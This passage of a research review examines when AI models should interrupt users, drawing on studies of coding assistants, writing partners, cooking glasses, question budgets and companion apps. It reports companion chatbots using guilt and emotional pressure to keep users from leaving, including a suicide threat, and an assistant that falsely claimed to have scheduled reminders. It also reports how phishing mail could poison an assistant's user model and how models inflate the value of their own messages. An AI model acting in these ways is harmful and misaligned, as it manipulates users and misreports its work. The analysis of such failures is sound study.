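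Three deliveries a day suit only messages that can wait. A message that arrives at a random time between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. will be held for three hours on average. If an interruption costs 43 cents, that wait is justified only when the message loses less than about 14 cents of value an hour, and the television discount loses $3.60 an hour. An assistant would therefore need several rules at once. The email tool that Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani built had separate maximum-wait settings for low, medium and high urgency, and it forecast how many interruptions each setting would produce.

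Batching also leaves the number of messages unchanged unless the assistant combines or drops some of them. After the trial, participants greatly underestimated how many notifications they received, and said they wanted about half as many as they had estimated.

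## Tests of timing with people who use AI assistants

Most of the evidence for delivering messages at task boundaries or in batches comes from studies of emails, news alerts and laboratory exercises, in which the software delivered messages it hadn't written. Since 2025, several teams have tested the timing of suggestions that a language model writes. Many of them studied programmers, because a code editor can log what people do and programming has clear boundaries, such as when someone runs a program.

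In an early test, *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave programmers a chat assistant that made suggestions without being asked. The programmers worked on set tasks in a web-based editor. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude from this work that a proactive assistant can act as a "second pair of eyes" and catch problems a programmer has overlooked, but that suggestions at regular intervals interrupt people and make it harder to focus. They therefore looked for better moments to make suggestions, this time in developers' everyday work.

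### Commits and rejected edits

JetBrains tested ProAIDE, an assistant that suggested ways to improve the quality of code. For five working days, 15 professional developers used it on their own projects in a JetBrains code editor. A short notice could appear after a developer gave the AI an unclear instruction, rejected an edit it had proposed, or committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history). The developer could open the suggestion in a chat panel, dismiss the notice or ignore it.

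| When the notice appeared | What the assistant offered | Position on screen | Notices | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an unclear instruction | Guidance and ideas for better code | Near the cursor | 35 | 46% |
| After a rejected edit | Reasons for the edit, or alternatives | Near the cursor | 39 | 31% |
| After a commit | A review of the changes | Upper-right corner | 155 | 52% |

Developers actively dismissed 62 percent of the notices that followed a rejected edit, and one said the notices felt "like advertisement". Another said that after a commit, developers are "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to the commit being a task boundary, when people have attention to spare.

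That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate timing, because each trigger also brought a different kind of suggestion. Someone who has just turned down the AI's work may not want more of it, whatever the timing. The notice about a commit also appeared in a corner of the screen, away from the code. And developers opened 46 percent of the notices about unclear instructions, which arrived in the middle of a task. There were only 35 of those notices, so the six-point gap between them and the commit notices could easily be due to chance. A cleaner test would randomly show the same suggestion, such as a warning about a slow function, either immediately or after the next commit.

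Opening a suggestion is also a weak sign that it helped. Only four of the 15 developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and seven felt comfortable accepting them. One complained that the assistant's suggestions on a commit were just a summary of its changes. Another learned from the assistant that loading a file might cause an error, a problem they had missed while following a guide. The log would have recorded engagement in both cases, because the first developer had to open the review to find out that it contained only a summary.

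Kuo and colleagues report that developers' reactions stayed stable over the five days, which they take as a sign that developers didn't tire of the commit reviews. But the number of computers in use fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth. If the developers who found the notices annoying were the ones who stopped, the rates could stay level even if the average developer's opinion got worse.

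### Faster to read, no faster to finish

In the JetBrains study, developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret a proactive suggestion, compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had requested. Interpretation time ran from when code appeared in the chat until the developer clicked to accept or copy it. The averages therefore leave out suggestions that developers read carefully and then rejected, which took up their time without benefit.

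The proactive and requested suggestions also differed in form. Most proactive ones were patches that a developer could apply with a click. Example snippets, which take longer to adapt, made up 15 percent of the proactive suggestions and 42 percent of the requested ones. People may also ask for help mainly with harder problems. The statistical test was also unsuitable, because it is meant for matched pairs and the researchers drew 33 sessions at random from each group.

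Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found a similar difference in a more controlled setting. They asked 18 computer science students to write three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler, each with a different version of an assistant based on GPT-4. One version answered only when the student asked. Another also sent messages and edited code without being asked, but didn't show on screen where it was working. The full version, Codellaborator, added a moving cursor for the AI, a bubble showing its status, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

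| Average for each version | Only answered requests | Proactive, no visible presence | Proactive, visible presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to interpret a response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Felt disruptive (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Aware of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Students dealt with each response much faster when the assistant was proactive, but they didn't finish their programs significantly sooner. They took just under 17 minutes on average, and 18 people are too few to reveal a small difference between versions. Still, saving 15 seconds on each response doesn't help much if there are more of them or the student has to find their place again afterwards.

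Both proactive versions felt much more disruptive than the one that waited. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and local conversations eased the disruption, but the drop from 4.6 to 3.8 could be due to chance. Some students found the moving cursor distracting.

### Good moments with nothing to say

The two proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with the assistant in 53.3 percent of these cases, ignored it or didn't notice in 34.7 percent, and were disrupted in 12.1 percent. They responded most often after pasting in several lines of code (73 percent), writing a comment (69 percent) or running the program (67 percent).

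Finishing a block of code is also a task boundary, but students ignored about half of the messages that arrived then. Many of these messages only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the student needed more help. When a program has just failed, there is usually an error to explain. Running a program is therefore a good time to offer help, because the student has stopped typing and the offer is more useful.

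The assistant also spoke up when a student had done nothing for 30 seconds, on the theory that an idle person has attention to spare. This worked badly. Students said they were usually thinking and preferred to ask for help themselves if they couldn't solve the problem. Selecting code was another misleading signal, because some students did it out of habit to help them concentrate on a passage.

The 12.1 percent figure for disruptions reflects the quality of the advice as much as its timing, because Pu and colleagues defined a disruption as a message that the student turned to, found unhelpful and then dismissed or undid. A useless message would therefore count as a disruption even if it came at an ideal moment, while a useful message would count as engagement even if it interrupted the student's train of thought.

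Pu and colleagues also report that disruptions were most common while students were writing code to carry out a plan, with 18 cases. A high count is unsurprising because this stage made up 38 percent of all interactions. Based on their percentages, there were about 55 disruptions in all. More than half came while students were planning, reading or rearranging code, although these stages together made up only 29 percent of interactions. These totals include conversations the students started, so they don't give the rate of disruption per proactive message. Even so, an assistant that stayed quiet only while people were writing new code would have prevented about a third of the disruptions.

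There were fewer disruptions during debugging, only four. The students knew something was wrong and expected a response, but two of them still didn't want help because they feared it would introduce more errors.

### Letting writers choose the moment

People who know how they work might be able to set an assistant's timing better than a designer can. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried letting users set the timing. Over a week, 16 employees of a large software company wrote reports, stories, essays and personal pieces. Each writer created AI "partners" with roles such as finding evidence or challenging an argument.

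Writers controlled the timing in two ways. They chose which events should make the system check for an opportunity to step in: a pause, the end of a sentence or a selection of text. They also described in ordinary words when the partner should do so, such as "when my language is too casual". After each event, a language model read the draft and recent keystrokes and picked at most two partners whose conditions were met.

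For 31 of the 54 partners, writers switched on all three events. They put the detail into the written conditions, which mostly described the draft, what they were doing or the help they might need next. In Horvitz's terms, they mostly specified when a suggestion would be valuable and said little about the cost of interrupting. The value may be easier to predict, because a writer can guess that the conclusion will need work but not when they will be in the middle of a good sentence.

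The partners appeared 1,100 times, and writers opened them about 42 percent of the time. Writers ignored 64 percent of appearances after a pause, 56 percent after the end of a sentence and 35 percent after a text selection. A pause can mean that someone is stuck or that they are concentrating, as Pu's students also found. Appearing after a selection worked better, probably because selecting text is close to making a request.

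The partners appeared nearly 17 times in an average 17-minute session, or about once a minute, yet writers rated the timing 7.9 out of 10 on average. The way the partners appeared may explain the rating. A small tag with a name and an emoji came up beside the draft and faded after 15 seconds, and the writer saw the suggestion only after clicking. Writers could decline by continuing to type. One called the fading "perfect because when I didn't want them, it kind of disappeared".

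This gives calm technology some support. But Zhang and colleagues had no version with louder notices for comparison, and people may judge assistants they designed themselves generously. The logs also can't show when a partner should have appeared and didn't, though one writer remembered such a moment: "Oh, come on. That was a good time for one to like pop in."

### Unwanted turns in a reply

An assistant's reply can be well timed, because it answers a question the user asked, and still disrupt them by raising something else. Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied such replies in *Precision Proactivity*. They gave 34 finance professionals up to ten hours to value a fictional tire manufacturer with help from ChatGPT, whose replies averaged about 400 words. ChatGPT never sent a message unprompted, so "proactive" here means that a reply contained information the user hadn't requested.

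Lepine and colleagues wanted to know how much mental effort the conversations demanded. They distinguished *intrinsic load*, the difficulty of the work itself, from *extraneous load*, the avoidable effort of dealing with badly organized or irrelevant information. They divided the valuation into subtasks and estimated extraneous load from how well the replies matched the subtasks the user was working on, rather than asking participants how they felt. Other finance experts graded the results from 0 to 5.

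Lepine and colleagues found that people who used more of ChatGPT's material on a subtask tended to get better grades for it. But an increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a grade about half a point lower, roughly three times the difference for intrinsic load. The worst problem was task switching, as when someone asks about a discount rate and the reply moves on to choosing comparable companies. Once the researchers accounted for task switching, replies that brought in distant concepts had no reliable link with lower grades. So the amount of extra information may matter less than whether it moves the user to a different task.

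These are correlations. A difficult subtask could produce both a muddled conversation and a poor grade, although the researchers tried to adjust for difficulty. They also estimated load from the transcripts, so nobody knows how strained the participants felt.

The effort also carried over from one exchange to the next. Users who wrote a disorganized prompt tended to write another, and disorganized replies tended to follow earlier disorganized replies. A disorganized prompt also slightly raised the chance of a disorganized reply, but the study found no reliable effect of replies on later prompts. These results suggest that neither the user nor the assistant corrects the other's disorganization. A program that judges each message separately, as the NEVA formula does, would miss disorganization that persists across a conversation.

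Extraneous load was strongly linked to lower grades among less experienced professionals. Among more experienced professionals, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero, perhaps because they can spot the useful paragraph and skip the rest.

### Cooking with smart glasses

*Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested timing away from a computer screen, with 20 people who made tea, hot dogs, quesadillas or sandwiches while wearing smart glasses with a camera and motion sensors. People often turn their heads when looking for the next ingredient, and their hand movements show whether they have just started a step or are about to finish it. A language model that can interpret images combined these clues with the recipe and displayed short instructions in the glasses. To avoid repetition, the system held back new advice until the person's progress had changed.

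Eighteen of the 20 participants found the assistant useful. Eight rated its timing as excellent and 11 as acceptable, and just over half said it was minimally intrusive. Recipes suit this kind of timing because people need to hear about the next step when they finish the current one. Few other messages are needed right at a break in the activity. News of a cheaper apartment, for example, may be less annoying at the end of a paragraph than in the middle, but it is no more useful.

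The mistakes mostly happened in the middle of a step. One participant was still scooping peanut butter and wanted more when the glasses announced that the step was done. The participants who noticed such errors generally put up with them, since they could see what was in the bowl. A user can't catch errors this way when the assistant misjudges something out of sight, such as the terms of a lease.

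Experience made a difference here too. Most of the four people who thought the help was too long or too frequent had made the dish before. One experienced cook disliked having to wait for an instruction on a short, simple step. Inexperienced cooks especially wanted help with the step they were on. Inexperienced finance professionals did worse when replies changed the subject. Beginners may need more help than experts, and help that stays closer to the task.

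Each session lasted only about five and a half minutes. Xu and colleagues also asked the participants to compare the system with three alternatives, and they rated it clearly better on every measure, including intrusiveness. But they judged the alternatives from videos, and watching an interruption is much less irritating than being interrupted while your hands are messy.

### After the click

These tests modestly support the older advice about boundaries. In small groups of people who were mostly at ease with technology, participants accepted help more readily at some boundaries than in the middle of a task, if the help was useful. They also disliked being interrupted while they were thinking, which an assistant can't detect from typing alone. How well a language model can find the right moments by itself is a separate question.

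But acceptance measures only the first minute or so, and some of the drawbacks appear later. Half of Pu's students came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it. Some welcomed this, but others worried that they no longer understood their own programs, and one said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". Whenever these students took the AI's code, the study counted it as effective engagement.

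The writers could ask a partner to write text for them, and they kept 84 percent of what it produced. One writer sometimes avoided the button because "we are prone to just maybe always click it". A high acceptance rate might mean that the suggestions were good, or that people had stopped deciding whether to accept them.

Eight of the 18 participants in the JetBrains field test kept using the assistant after the required five days, which suggests that they valued it or had become used to it. None of these studies lasted long enough to show which. Pielot and Rello contacted their volunteers again two years later, and only then learned that many had permanently changed their notification settings. In a similar follow-up, researchers could ask the students whether they can still debug a program alone, and the writers whether they would want those suggestions back.

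## How well language models decide when to speak

Horvitz's rule for offering help needs a probability, a benefit and two costs for every offer. Earlier systems got these figures from designers, users or classifiers trained on many examples. A language model can supply all four in reply to a prompt, for any suggestion it can describe. If its figures are accurate enough, this removes the main practical obstacle to using the rule.

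### Gumbo

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, tried this with an assistant called Gumbo. Gumbo takes screenshots as its user types and clicks. One model describes the screenshots, and another turns the descriptions into short statements about the user, each with a confidence score. After someone opens a wedding invitation, Gumbo might record that they are probably going to a friend's wedding (0.8) and own no suitable clothes (0.6).

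For each new statement, the model writes five suggestions, such as a search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. It then estimates the four figures for each suggestion. Gumbo shows the suggestions whose probability of being useful is above Horvitz's threshold *p*\*.

More information about the user can make a model more selective. The paper's first author, who was rushing to finish it, asked a language model to pick out his important notifications. It let through every notification, including one about an ice cream recipe. When the prompt also included Gumbo's statements about him, the model let through only a conference registration deadline. The researchers chose this one example, so it doesn't show how often the extra information helps.

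Even with this information, suggestions would occasionally "still pour through". Shaikh and colleagues attributed this to Horvitz's rule, which evaluates each offer separately, and capped suggestions at one a minute. The cap prevents bursts but still allows up to 480 suggestions in an eight-hour day.

Overestimating benefits would also produce too many suggestions, and the researchers' tests don't rule this out. The researchers did check the statements about users in a study of 18 people's email. Participants judged 76 percent of the statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. When the confidence scores were wrong, they were usually too low. But a model can correctly infer that someone is moving to another city and still misjudge how useful a suggestion about the move would be to them.

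Five people then ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, with no suggestions on the first day. All of them knew the authors or knew someone who did, and one said that without that personal trust, "I would never install this thing". Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Gumbo gave one participant a moving plan that accounted for their roommate, budget and move-in date. Two of the five wanted to keep the assistant.

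About 21 percent of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, although it had no way to send any. Gumbo also offered help with things that participants were just finishing or had already done. A task is easiest to recognize from screenshots while someone is working on it, but by then they may no longer need help.

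Before saving an observation, Gumbo also uses its existing information about the user to predict whether they would expect it to keep the new information. A bank password should fail this check. In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy preferences. One was surprised to see friends' names. Another had received a phishing email, which the model treated as evidence of the participant's own interests. An attacker could exploit this mistake, for instance by sending fake invoices until the assistant infers that its user urgently needs to pay one.

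The audit made a different mistake in the five-day trial. It let Gumbo save inferences about sensitive topics because one participant had viewed and discussed those topics with other people. The participant wanted the audit to be stricter than their own behavior implied.

### Choosing a moment in a live conversation

In Gumbo's trial, both the timing and the quality of the suggestions varied. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, isolated timing with a test called PITCH, in which the message is fixed and a model chooses only when to send it.

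In one study, 89 people chatted by text in groups of two to four, either about a research question or about plans for a trip or event. They then wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have added, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. The members of each group read their transcript and marked the best point for each message and the range of acceptable points, or said that it shouldn't appear at all. They agreed on the best point for only 30 percent of messages, but for 77 percent, at least one point was acceptable to everyone in the group.

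The researchers gave the messages to 15 language models. In the live version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to sending the message at that point, and a "yes" was final. People who hadn't been in the conversations also did the live version.

| Who chose, and what they could see | Chose someone's ideal point | Chose a point someone found acceptable |
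|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, live, with the next five turns visible | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models could recognize a good moment to speak when they could compare it with all the others, but in the live version they often spoke too early. Of their live messages, 46.4 percent came before any group member would have accepted them, and only 1 percent came too late for everyone. People outside the group were too early 39.7 percent of the time, even though they could earn a bonus for good timing.

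Models varied widely around the average. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, hit an ideal point 32.8 percent of the time, more often than the outsiders, while the worst did so 6.2 percent of the time. The group members had already read how the conversation ended, so nobody deciding live could be expected to match them.

Wang and colleagues also used a model to classify the reasons models gave for speaking. In 92.8 percent of cases, the only reason was that the message was relevant to the current turn. Another 7 percent of cases included an argument that the moment was right, and 0.14 percent, or about six out of 4,349, included some consideration of waiting. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the models had to decide whether to insert the message now and weren't told that a better moment might come later.

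A model that must decide at every turn whether to speak is also likely to speak too early. Suppose it should stay silent for 20 turns and has a 3 percent chance of wrongly speaking at each one. The chance that it stays silent for all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent, so it will speak too early 46 percent of the time. A model that looks accurate on any single decision can therefore be unreliable over a whole conversation, and much more so over a working day.

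PITCH is easier than an assistant's real job, which includes recognizing the many messages that should never be sent. People who knew what the conversation had lacked wrote the test's messages, and group members found a place for them in 96 percent of their judgments. The test also covers only one message at a time, so it can't show how a group would feel about several in a row.

### Learning to wait

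Language models also interrupt each other too soon. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes a guessing game in which one model described a secret word and another could interrupt when it was ready to guess. When a small Llama model was prompted that it could interrupt, its success rate fell from 74 to 50 percent. The conversations also became a third longer, because the model interrupted before it had enough information to guess correctly.

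The researchers then trained the guesser on the consequences of interrupting. They simulated the rest of the game from each point where the guesser could have cut in, and labeled an interruption as good only if it shortened the conversation without lowering the chance of success. After this training, the success rate returned to 74 percent, and the conversations were about a quarter shorter than without interruptions. This method is hard to apply to people because researchers can't replay someone's afternoon with and without an interruption, as they can with a game between two programs.

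Designers can also use a fixed rule to make the assistant wait. Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jarvis*, an assistant that reads a document and speaks aloud about it in online meetings. A language model flags a missing or misstated fact, and a second check looks for signs that the participants have already dealt with it. Jarvis speaks only if the problem persists over several turns and it can cite a sentence in the document.

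In synthetic discussions, Jarvis stayed silent in 97 percent of cases where participants corrected themselves. It spoke up in 91 percent of cases where they lacked a fact and 77 percent of cases where they left a mistake uncorrected. In live meetings with 23 people, 163 of its 164 interventions contained correct or partly correct information. When asked to choose, participants preferred a version that raised its hand and waited for permission.

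The rule works because the document shows whether there is anything to correct. An assistant deciding whether to tell its user about an apartment at 2:10 has no document it could check to find out whether the user wants to hear about it then.

### A small gate in front of a large model

In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the decision to a much smaller program, called a gate, instead of the language model. The gate represents computer activity as a graph, a network of points and links. Each action, such as opening a file, is a point linked to the actions before and after it and to the files, programs, web pages and searches involved. During training, the gate learns how to combine information from linked points, so it can connect an edit to a report with an edit to the same report an hour earlier.

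The gate then predicts the probability that the current action warrants help and scores each linked file or program for relevance. If the probability is at least 0.5, the gate calls a language model, which writes a suggestion from the recent history and the scored items.

Liu and colleagues compared gates by how often they gave a higher score to a moment that called for help than to one that didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. The graph-based gate was right 73.8 percent of the time and the best language model 66.8 percent. Both did worse at picking out moments when the assistant should say nothing, at 63.9 and 59.7 percent respectively.

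The graph-based gate was also faster, taking 11 milliseconds per decision, while the language models took between 40 milliseconds and almost four seconds. Speed matters because these decisions are frequent. One published assistant checks its user's activity every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. At that frequency, a gate with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would send two or three unwanted messages an hour.

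With the gate in place, the precision of one language model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 15 to 57 percent. Precision here is the share of its suggestions that an automated judge found acceptable. The model missed hardly any more opportunities than before. But the gate was not the only change, because the model also received the list of relevant items and a new prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on 14 language models, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of opportunities an assistant catches. Choosing the moments added an average of 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant items with random ones lowered the score by 8.6 points. Therefore, knowing what to write about seems to have mattered more than knowing when to write, although random items may be worse than no items.

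The gate was trained to recognize good moments using ProactiveAgent, a public collection of recorded and simulated computer use. In training, a moment usually counted as right for help if the assistant in that collection had made a suggestion then. Nobody measured interruption costs, so the gate may have learned when that assistant tended to speak. The test also does little to penalize assistants that speak often, since only about 14 percent of its moments rule out every suggestion.

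If the gate decides before the message is written, the wording can't sway it, but the gate also can't distinguish a valuable message from a trivial one about the same file.

### The value of a question

Assistants also interrupt to ask for information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a method for deciding whether a question is worth asking. Suppose an assistant must book one of two apartment viewings and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its user prefers the first. The right booking is worth $10 to the user and the wrong one is worth nothing. Booking the first viewing without asking is worth $6 on average, while asking first guarantees the $10, so the question is worth $4. If answering costs the user $1, the assistant should ask. If it is already 95 percent sure, the question is worth only 50 cents, so it should book without asking.

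In their method, the model supplies the probabilities, generates the possible answers and estimates how each would change those probabilities. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. But the researchers set the stakes in advance, such as 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. An assistant at work would also have to estimate how much each answer matters to its user.

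### Interruption budgets

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared an adapted version of this method with a simple cap on the number of questions, which it calls an interruption budget. Eight language models handled requests about retail orders, flights, telephone service and online shopping. Another model played the customers and gave details only when asked. Identity checks and other exchanges required by company rules didn't count toward the budget.

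Counting questions treats a necessary one the same as a pointless one, so the researchers defined a user-attention cost:

*A* = Σ [1 + *e*(*q*) + *w*(*q*)]

The sum covers every optional question *q* in a session. The term *e*(*q*) is the effort of reading the question and equals 1 − *r*/20, where *r* is a readability score from 0 to 20. The term *w*(*q*) reflects how avoidable it is and equals 1 − *v*/10, where *v* is a value score from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores. A question has high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up.

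Each question therefore has a cost between 1 and 3 units. Asking a customer which size they want might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, giving a cost of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 1.2 units. Asking them to confirm the only order they have might score 16 for readability and 1 for value, giving a cost of 2.1 units.

To check the formula, two people compared pairs of transcripts with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the transcript with the higher cost more tiring 75 percent of the time. The value score accounted for most of this agreement, while question length predicted little. Pointless questions may therefore tire people more than long ones. But the judges only read the conversations and didn't have to answer anything. The formula also doesn't account for what the user is doing, so a question gets the same cost during a client presentation as on a quiet evening.

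| How the agent decided to ask | Task reward | User-attention cost | Value of its questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Cap of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Same cap, plus a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

The researchers rescaled all three measures, and 100 on the cost scale stands for 15 units.

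Caps of one, two and three questions cut the cost by 73, 52 and 36 percent. Agents with a cap kept between 86 and 94 percent of the reward they earned without one, but they could earn much of that reward without asking anything. Of the reward that questions added, caps of one, two and three preserved 49, 71 and 80 percent.

The value-of-information gate left the cost about the same, partly because it didn't stop every unhelpful message. It checked requests for clarification but not requests for confirmation or suggestions, and in most of the tasks it delivered a question that it still rejected after two revisions. Its estimates of a question's value were also poor. In a sample of the questions it approved, these estimates had zero correlation with the judge's scores.

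A stricter version checked every optional message and blocked the ones it rejected. It cut questions by about half, but agents earned 4.2 fewer points than with a cap that took up the same amount of attention. The adapted gate estimated how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty but not how much that would improve the customer's result, so these findings don't refute Dong and colleagues' original method.

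In the last row of the table, the same language model reviews each question before asking it, comparing it with a record of what the customer has said and what the agent has found out. This removed 20 percent of the least valuable questions and 5 percent of the most valuable. Without the record, the review did more harm than good. A model seems to judge its own questions better when it has facts to check them against. Even with the record, the model sometimes mistook the options on a product page for things the customer had said they wanted.

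Some models also need a limit on questions much less than others. On the telephone tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

All of these questions belonged to tasks the simulated customer had requested, so the tests could compare the burden of asking with progress on the task. An unrequested suggestion often has no task to measure it against. If an assistant offers to plan a weekend that its user hadn't thought about, it may have only its own estimate of how much they would enjoy the plan.

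### When a model scores its own messages

In Gumbo and in the value-of-information gate, the model that proposes a message also estimates what the message is worth. A high estimate usually favors the system's measured performance, because an assistant that stays silent completes no tasks and gets no suggestions accepted. A company that measures success by use also has no reason to correct estimates that are too high. Tuning a model on these measures could raise its estimates even if nobody intended it.

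Even unbiased estimates of value can lead an assistant to interrupt when it shouldn't, if it can generate any number of suggestions. Suppose every suggestion is worth 10 cents to the user and an interruption costs 32 cents, so the assistant should send none. If its estimates are off by a random amount, up to 30 cents in either direction, a single suggestion has a 13 percent chance of looking worth more than 32 cents. If the assistant writes 20 and picks the one with the highest estimate, that chance rises to 94 percent. When it sends that suggestion, which is the one it overestimated most, the user loses 22 cents.

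Horvitz's email software could only wait for other people to write, whereas Gumbo writes five suggestions for every new thing it learns, and rejecting them doesn't stop it from writing more. Drafts also kept coming in Zhang and colleagues' experiment after the strict gate rejected them. At its higher threshold, the gate rejected 94 percent of the drafts it reviewed, and in one session it reviewed 86.

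A cap of three messages a day limits an assistant to three, however much its model overestimates the value of each message. But the assistant may not choose the right three, and if the estimates are as poor as those of the value-of-information gate, the choice is close to random. It may have used all three on a recipe and two discounts before a landlord's offer arrives at four o'clock. Agents can also put more into each message. In the customer-service tests, each message contained about two questions on average but counted only once toward the cap.

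Users' reactions could correct the estimates, but only if the gate uses them as more than evidence for the model to interpret. When a Gumbo user gives a suggestion a thumbs down, the program records a sentence saying that the user disliked it, and the same model that overestimated the suggestion decides how much weight to give that sentence.

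## Emotional and persuasive messages

A gate can learn from users' reactions only if they reflect the value of a message. Reactions are a fair guide when a message reports a price drop or a missed error, but a poor one when it exists mainly to get a reaction. The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, because many of their users say goodbye before they leave.

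### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three collections, 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "ttyl". In some groups of long conversations, more than half did. A program can therefore often tell that someone is about to leave.

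The researchers then audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the chatbot's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used a tactic to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, and including it lowers the overall figure to 31 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies described the chatbot as hurt, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the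 user back.

The audit didn't involve real users, so it doesn't show how often real users receive such replies, particularly after months with the same companion. The replies also answered a message from the user, so they weren't proactive.

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye when the researchers told them to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies without chatting and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

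| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

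The hint about "one more thing" raised the number of messages by more than 14 times the neutral figure. In absolute terms, that is about three extra messages and 80 extra seconds. Some of the increase was almost guaranteed, because people naturally respond to such a hint by asking what the thing is. The participants also hadn't chosen to leave, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who had.

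Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five manipulative replies. It didn't make people stay longer, which suggests that angry users wrote back briefly to object. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving. About 15 percent of users reacted negatively, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", while over 40 percent answered politely.

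The third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hint works only after a longer chat. It was as effective after five minutes as after 15. Compared with a neutral goodbye, the hint made people more curious but didn't increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

### A good moment for a bad message

A goodbye is one of the clearest task boundaries an assistant could detect. The user has finished a conversation, still has the phone in hand, and isn't in the middle of writing anything. If the user immediately replies "What is it?" to a message sent then, its timing would also pass a test based on response speed, like the one for Yahoo! JAPAN's breakpoint detector. The message can still be disruptive, because people sometimes say goodbye when their bus arrives, but a program with access only to the chat would have no reason to wait.

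Some of these appeals, such as "You're leaving already?", also make sense only when the user is ending the conversation. A rule that favors speaking at task boundaries can therefore favor the moment when the appeal works. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test the hint at other points in a conversation, so their experiments can't show how much of its effect came from the timing.

Suppose a message at this moment has an interruption cost of 2 cents. The program has learned that people usually answer such messages, so it estimates the benefit at 5 cents and the net value at 3 cents, and sends the message. But if the user thought it over the next day, knowing how the program chose its words, they would value the message at −30 cents. The real net value is therefore −32 cents. The program estimated the interruption cost correctly but overestimated the message's benefit by 35 cents.

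Better timing can't correct this error, because finding a moment when an interruption costs nothing raises the program's estimate of the net value to 5 cents. A designer could block the message by setting the interruption cost above 5 cents, but this would also block every useful message worth less than that cost.

Data on what users do next may not reveal the error either. The hint got the most replies, and people who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read the neutral goodbye. They did rate it as more manipulative when the researchers asked, but a company that tracked only replies and cancellations would miss this and conclude that the hint was its best message.

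The −30 is invented, and it is probably too harsh for one hint that takes up a minute and a half. It is more plausible for some of the messages people have received from companions they had known for months.

### Companions that resist being left

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman said that when she wanted to end the relationship, her companion wrote that it would kill itself if she left. This scared her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had based the companion on someone in a book who had a mental illness, which may explain the threat, though the platform still delivered it.

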